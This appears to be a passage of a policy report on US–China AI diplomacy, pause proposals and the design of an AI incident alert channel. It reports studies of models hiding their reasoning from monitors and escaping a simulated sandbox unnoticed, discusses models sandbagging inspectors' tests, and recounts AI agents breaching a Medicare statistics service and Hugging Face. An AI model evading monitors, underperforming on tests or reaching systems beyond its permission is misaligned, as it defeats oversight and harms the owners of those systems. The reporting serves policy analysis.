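
Legislators could avoid the problem of better algorithms by limiting what models can do, as the SAFE AI Act draft would allow. Such a limit depends on tests that accurately measure what models can do. On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published evidence on the closely related problem of monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*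 (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

ifeng Tech's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the main results. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

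In another test, the researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The researchers tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

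These experiments did not test compliance with a treaty, but they are relevant to it. A government that wanted to hide a model's progress could instruct it to do badly in an inspector's test. The inspector might look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but models are learning to work without such reasoning or to control what they write in it. A national regulator is better placed, because evaluators working inside a company can compare test results with how its staff use the model every day. Foreign inspectors would rarely get that much access. Capability limits therefore look more workable as domestic law than as the main term of a US–China agreement. The two countries could more easily check a limit on chips, which are physical objects that both sides can count.

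### The case against a pause

Critics' first objection to a pause is that a rival would cheat. The technical evidence supports this objection more for low caps and hidden sites than for caps near today's largest training runs. Leaders will be strongly tempted to cheat if they believe superintelligence would give its owner lasting dominance, but they have little to gain by cheating if they believe it would probably destroy its makers too. Scher and colleagues rely on the second belief. They report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and argue that no government should accept such a risk. A leader who thought the danger much smaller could sign the treaty just to slow the other side, so both governments would have to be convinced of the danger.

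The second objection is that the United States would lose its lead. MIRI estimates that an American pause without China might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and the treaty it proposes would give up the American lead altogether. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from the output of American models and could steal American algorithms. This argument would justify a modest American slowdown, but it weakens as Chinese companies approach the frontier.

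A pause would also delay benefits, including medical ones, and the loss would grow with each year of a halt that might last decades. MIRI's draft would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars and let people keep today's models. These provisions would reduce the loss, but some benefits may need more capable general models.

Critics also fear that enforcement would concentrate power, because governments would track chips, supervise computing and question researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Their comparison assumes that somebody would soon build one and keep control of it. Even if they are right, the United States and China would be the only initial members of their executive council, and other countries would have to accept the pair's authority over their computing.

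Timing is a problem for supporters of a pause as well. During the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961, Soviet designers prepared for its end, and AI companies could likewise stockpile chips and ideas during a pause. A pause could also come too late. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that once a model can do much of AI research itself, governments must control the use of existing models as well as new training. *Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees signed eight months later, said that their companies believed this point could be close.

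### Whether it is an arms race

Some scholars reject the term "arms race" for this competition. Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), argued that military spending on AI was too small to qualify and that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He still worried that armies would rush unsafe systems into service for fear of falling behind. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could itself make caution look like defeat and draw governments into a race they might otherwise avoid.

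By 2026 Washington was restricting chip sales explicitly to stay ahead of China, and Trump was saying that whoever wins AI wins. That fits the usual meaning of an arms race, but the companies that spend most of the money have other motives. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another for customers and staff, and would do so even if every Chinese laboratory closed. China's government has also put much of its effort into spreading AI through factories and public services, which depends less on having the most capable model.

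The choice of term affects which remedy looks sensible. A treaty makes sense if fear of China drives American development, because a verified Chinese halt should then slow it. If commercial rivalry drives it, a Chinese halt would change little until Congress restrained American companies, and China would have no reason to comply while they carried on. Both motives are clearly at work, so a US–China limit on frontier AI would need domestic laws behind it in each country. China's leaders can already order their companies to stop, but the only bill in the US Congress that directly addresses the pace of development is still a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor.

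## US–China government talks on AI risk, 2023 to December 2026

American and Chinese government talks on AI have dealt with shared dangers, warnings and human control of weapons. The two governments have not publicly negotiated over a pause in AI development or a cap on compute. Officials held one meeting on AI in 2024, and the next known one took place in September 2026.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

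Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on the risks of advanced AI when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Two weeks earlier both countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain. They were also competing hard, and in October the US Commerce Department had tightened its year-old controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China. The presidents made no promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, although press reports before the summit had suggested they would.

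Officials took six months to arrange a one-day meeting. In Geneva on 14 May 2024, Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department met a Chinese delegation led by Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America. In separate accounts, both governments described the talks as constructive. According to the American account, US officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China. According to the Chinese account, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to lead in governing the technology. Washington had already said it would not negotiate over those restrictions. The delegations announced no agreement and never held a second round.

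Biden and Xi got further by themselves. In Lima on 16 November 2024 they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the wording Lonergan quotes, and both governments published the commitment. It covers only the final decision, so a president who ordered a launch because software had misread a radar signal would still have complied. The commitment also required little change, since neither country was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles. Still, it is more specific than anything the two governments have jointly published on AI since.

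### The lapse of 2025

The official talks stopped when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. In February the United States refused to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris, which China signed. By April the two governments had raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 percent. In July Trump's AI plan directed American officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that govern AI. Three days later China proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October, the Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among possible areas of cooperation, but no talks followed that year.

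Scientists and former officials kept meeting without their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety brought leading Chinese and Western researchers together in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. At the Beijing meeting, they proposed "red lines" for developers, including a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

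These meetings could not commit anyone to anything, but they maintained a group of people who had already thought about the details. When Washington proposed an incident alert system in September 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy could say at once that it would need named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. He said the system would not require the two sides to trust each other first (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

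### How AI came back through the trade talks

The Trump administration's interest in talks grew along with its worry about new models. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent praised Mythos, a model that Anthropic, its developer, described as very good at finding software vulnerabilities. He put the American lead over China at only three to six months, according to the Miami Herald. At the Beijing summit in May he said the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. He did not think they would be having that discussion if China were ahead, and he expected to roll out American practices and values to the rest of the world (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he said the "biggest risk" for America on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead,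 Bessent says*).

The Cold War record only partly supports the idea that one side's lead makes its rival more willing to negotiate. Moscow put off missile talks in 1967 and agreed to them a year later, when it had closed much of the gap.

Accounts differ on what the presidents settled in Beijing. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that they agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks. According to Lim and Kok, the presidents discussed an official dialogue but did not formalize it. Officials did not meet until four months later.

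By then the rivalry had intensified. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models through "malicious campaigns". Beijing called the charge groundless. In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development for safety and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

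On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, adds that Greer ruled out discussing export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Xinhua, China's state news agency, listed AI among the subjects of the talks but did not mention the American proposal.

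China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and national security staff had run the Geneva meeting, but in New York the officials negotiating tariffs also handled AI. This gave AI a regular forum, since the trade consultations were in their eighth round, but it also means that a collapse of the trade talks could stop the AI talks.

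Leaving out chips probably made the meeting possible. Similarly, American and Soviet negotiators reached the 1963 hotline agreement after Moscow agreed to discuss it separately from general disarmament. But Beijing has not dropped the subject of chips and can raise it again whenever Washington wants something from the dialogue.

### The September texts and Bessent's agenda

After Xi's state visit, both governments published short summaries of what they had agreed on AI. The summaries are nearly identical, which suggests officials negotiated the wording line by line. Apart from the terms "AI" and "super intelligence", the main difference is the date. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs expected it "in November 2026", so only the American wording allowed for an earlier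 meeting.

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), although Beijing's own text does not use the term. The difference may never matter, but officials who write rules for reporting an "SI incident" will have to agree on whether a fault in an ordinary chatbot counts.

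Neither text defines an incident. Bessent's proposal of 20 September covered only events that threatened national security, but the published versions omit that condition. The omission could mean that the channel will cover smaller incidents too, or only that the negotiators put off deciding.

In its own account of the presidents' conversation, Beijing added that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that people must keep AI under their control. Trump said during the visit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A few days later, a Chinese spokesperson confirmed that Beijing was willing to continue the exchanges (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

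Bessent gave the fullest public description of the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge of the technology. He also expected them to set up a direct channel to promptly alert each other to serious incidents involving their models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

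So far this agenda is an American expectation. Shi and Liu's (2026) Xinhua report on the same speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, mentions a dialogue on shared risks but not model testing or the alert channel.

### New chip rules and the Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again, the US Commerce Department extended its chip restrictions to overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Without this rule, a Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can rent one in another country over the internet. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence and that Chinese companies had ordered few. If so, the rule on renting may have affected them more than the existing limit on sales.

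Scott (2026) wrote in *AI Chip Dispute And Expiring Trade Truce Cloud Trump's Shenzhen Summit* that the dispute could overshadow the meeting. But Beijing did not cancel it, and Xi took the rare step of welcoming Trump at the airport.

The two governments then described the presidents' discussion of AI differently. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions no such agreement. According to this account, Xi said that the two countries should work together against the security risks of AI and keep the technology under human control, and Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

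| Date | Statement | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| September 2026 | People must keep AI under their control | China |
| 19 November 2026 | The two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control | China, as Xi's words |
| 20 November 2026 | No "major military operation" without a human being involved | United States, in Bessent's interview |

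Xi's words in Shenzhen added almost nothing to the Chinese statement of September. They were not specifically about weapons, and "human control" can mean several things to the Chinese government. Lonergan points out that China worries that AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule as well as international security.

Bessent's description is also inconsistent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then spoke only of major military actions. A drone that chose on its own which truck to attack would break the first rule but not the second, which would also allow most of the autonomous weapons that governments are discussing in Geneva.

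The presidents may well have agreed on something like this in private. Beijing has said similar things before, and Bessent had no obvious reason to invent the conversation. But China has not publicly accepted any rule on military decisions beyond the one on nuclear weapons, so American officials could not easily hold it to Bessent's account.

### The exchange due in November

There is no public evidence that the promised exchange took place in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments had still not announced a date two days before the Shenzhen summit. Bessent did not mention a separate meeting when he listed the trip's results.

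It seems unlikely that officials met quietly, because China's commerce ministry had announced the September dialogue within four days and both governments had advertised the next one. The governments could technically keep the promise by counting the presidents' own conversation as the exchange, but that hour also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan, which left little time to discuss how to test a model.

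Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump said in early December that Xi would come, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, that the United States had cut the summit's agenda so far that diplomats saw it mainly as a backdrop for the two men. The two governments' known unfinished business is trade, as they have yet to complete tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and their tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027. Neither has announced an AI agreement for Miami.

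### What an incident channel needs

The United States and China must first agree on when to send a warning. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union did this for nuclear accidents. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems if these could create such a risk. The duty to notify depended on how dangerous an incident might look or become, even if it had not yet caused harm.

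The earlier example of an accident that a rival might take for an attack shows where a government would set its own threshold. Let p be the chance that the rival misreads the incident and retaliates, and b the chance that it believes a warning. Retaliation would mean a loss of 10. If the warning costs the sender c in embarrassment and lost secrets, it is worth sending when

10 × p × b > c.

If c is 0.5 and the rival believes every warning, a government should report any incident with more than a 5 percent chance of being misread. The threshold rises to 10 percent if the rival believes only half the warnings, and to 40 percent if the incident also involves a secret model, which raises c to 2. Even a government acting sensibly in its own interest would therefore stay silent about many dangerous incidents when distrust and secrecy combine. A written rule could correct this by committing both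 sides to a lower reporting threshold than either would choose alone.

The International Health Regulations already include a rule of this kind. A government must notify the World Health Organization of an outbreak if it answers yes to any two of four questions, such as whether the outbreak is unusual and whether it could spread abroad. Under a rule for AI, a government could ask whether a model acted without permission, whether it reached systems in the other country, whether that country might mistake the incident for an attack, and whether the incident was still going on.

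The channel also needs staff on duty day and night who can understand a technical message and know whom to alert. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a good model for the routine work, but their staff deal with governments' own missiles, while AI incidents will usually begin inside a company. Lim and Kok note that the plan gives the private sector no role. Unless each government can get quick answers from its country's AI developers, its duty officer will often know less than the other government's.

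Each side must be able to tell that a message really came from the other. For the 1963 hotline, Washington and Moscow gave each other code tapes. The United States and China could use digital signatures, which the sender creates with a secret key and the receiver checks with a matching public one. Each side would have to keep its secret key on a machine outside ordinary networks, since an AI system that broke into those networks might steal the key and forge a warning. The receiver could confirm an alarming message through a second channel, such as a call through the embassy.

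A signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. A government whose hackers have been caught could use the channel to officially blame a runaway model. To be believed, the sender would have to provide evidence, such as records of the model's actions that match traces on the victim's computers.

Reply time matters more with software than with ships. Suppose a group of AI agents breaks into a new network every ten minutes. In 2001, Chinese officials left the American ambassador without an answer for 12 hours, long enough for the agents to reach 72 networks. They would reach three if the other government answered in half an hour. A full explanation might take days, so the rules could require a quick acknowledgement and a first report on whether the replying government had stopped the system.

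Finally, a warning must not reveal too much. The receiver needs to know which of its systems the model entered, when, and how to block it, but not how the model works. The hardest detail to share is the software flaw that let the model in, because the receiver must repair it but could also use it against others. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes.

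The US and Chinese governments have published almost no details about the channel. EconoTimes reports that they have not said who will staff it, what they must report or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, a technical fault could look like an attack.

### The Medicare breach as a test

An incident in Australia shows how such a channel might fail. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The magazine Information Age reported in November that the prime minister had called the direct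 effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Bessent's first proposal covered only national security events, so it would probably not have required a warning about this breach. The breach would have met the broader four-question test, because the model acted without permission and reached a system in another country. The choice of threshold therefore decides whether the channel covers the kind of incident most likely to happen often.

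A better hotline would not have fixed the delay by itself, because Australia is a close American ally and the two governments already had many ways to pass on a message. A warning has to go from the company to its own government and then to the foreign one, and a US–China channel would speed up only the second step. There is no public record of whether the US government knew before September, but either way the channel would need American and Chinese laws requiring developers to report such incidents within hours or days.

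Suppose the model had entered a Chinese government health database. Chinese security staff might have found the intrusion in June and traced it to an American company that works with the Pentagon. They would have had three months to wonder whether it was espionage. A warning in September would have come too late and might have looked like a cover story.

In that case, the most useful message would have been one from Beijing in June, asking Washington whether the intruder was American and saying where it was. The 1971 agreement allowed for such messages by covering unidentified objects as well as a country's own accidents. The AI channel should also cover unidentified intruders, because the victim may notice an intrusion before the developer does. Beijing would have to admit that someone had broken into its system, which it might not want to do, and Washington would have to investigate quickly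 enough to answer honestly.

The Medicare breach was also slow and fairly harmless. In July a group of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If they had attacked a Chinese bank or power company, officials would have needed the channel within minutes.

### What could break the talks

Chips have caused friction since Geneva. China wants more computing power, and the United States restricts its access in order to stay ahead. The dialogue has survived so far because both governments agreed to keep chips and AI risk apart, at least formally. The November rules tested that arrangement, and Xi met Trump anyway. But China also wanted tariff cuts and a successful summit that week, so its patience may not last if the truce ends in January.

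The accusation of model theft could do more harm to the talks themselves. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a better model's answers, which can save much of the cost of working out how to produce them. The American agencies alleged that the Chinese companies had probably acted with their government's knowledge. If American officials believe this, they will hesitate to explain in detail how their laboratories test models, since the methods may reveal what the models can do. Exchanging test methods is on Bessent's agenda.

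Taiwan is the most likely cause of a sudden break in the AI talks. In July 2024, Beijing halted preparations for nuclear talks over US arms sales to the island, and nothing in the September texts prevents it from suspending the AI dialogue for the same reason. In Shenzhen, according to Xiong, Xi linked American conduct on Taiwan to avoiding "major setbacks" in the relationship. Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. An AI incident would be most dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan, when Beijing is also most likely to stop responding to Washington.

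The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Bessent said on 10 November that the relationship between the two men now defines relations between their countries. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge" they would never have a problem (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Close ties between leaders can get officials moving quickly, but they also leave talks vulnerable to a change of leader. Biden's AI dialogue ended with his presidency. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and he could lose interest sooner. A staffed channel with written procedures would have a better chance of outlasting him, much as the nuclear centres outlasted the treaties they served.

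The two governments still have shared interests. Neither gains if a company's AI agents accidentally damage the other country's networks, or if faulty software starts a nuclear crisis. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalation. Both countries also have to worry about criminals using capable models, some of which anyone can download. These dangers persist when relations worsen, so they give both sides a reason to resume talks after a break, though they have not been enough to prevent one.

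### Who gains from talking

According to Chow, former American officials believe the talks give Washington useful insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Even in a guarded discussion, the questions Chinese experts ask about testing may reveal which failures they have seen, and the choice of delegates shows which ministry is in charge. At the SALT talks, a Soviet general asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of his civilian colleagues, which showed the Americans how little the Soviet foreign ministry knew about the forces it was negotiating over.

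China would also learn from the meetings, and because American companies are slightly ahead, Chinese officials could learn more than Americans from a detailed exchange of technical methods. Washington can limit this by discussing how to recognise and report a dangerous failure, but not how to build a better model.

The case against talks is that they give a rival time to catch up, and the United States leads by perhaps only three to six months. A president who wants a friendly summit may delay a chip rule or grant a licence, and China can use the extra computing power while its diplomats discuss safety. Critics can point to Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 chip to China, a few weeks after he met Xi. They can also argue that a dialogue without inspectors lets Beijing look responsible without giving anything up.

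The evidence from 2026 does not support this argument. The United States kept chip controls out of the September talks and tightened them days before the November summit. The H200 decision came when the two governments had no AI dialogue, so it is better evidence about trade bargaining than about risk talks. A dialogue that limits nothing also leaves American companies free to work at full speed. The danger would grow if Washington began to trade chips for safety promises it could not check, and having the same trade officials handle both subjects makes such a bargain easier.

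Beijing is suspicious too. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" approach as the main problem in the competition. Bessent's remarks in May about talking from a position of strength and exporting American values probably did little to change that view. Chinese officials could reasonably fear that Washington wants safety rules that lock in its lead, while American officials fear that Beijing wants talks that help it catch up. Both fears are much stronger reasons to reject a limit on AI development than to reject a telephone line for accidents.
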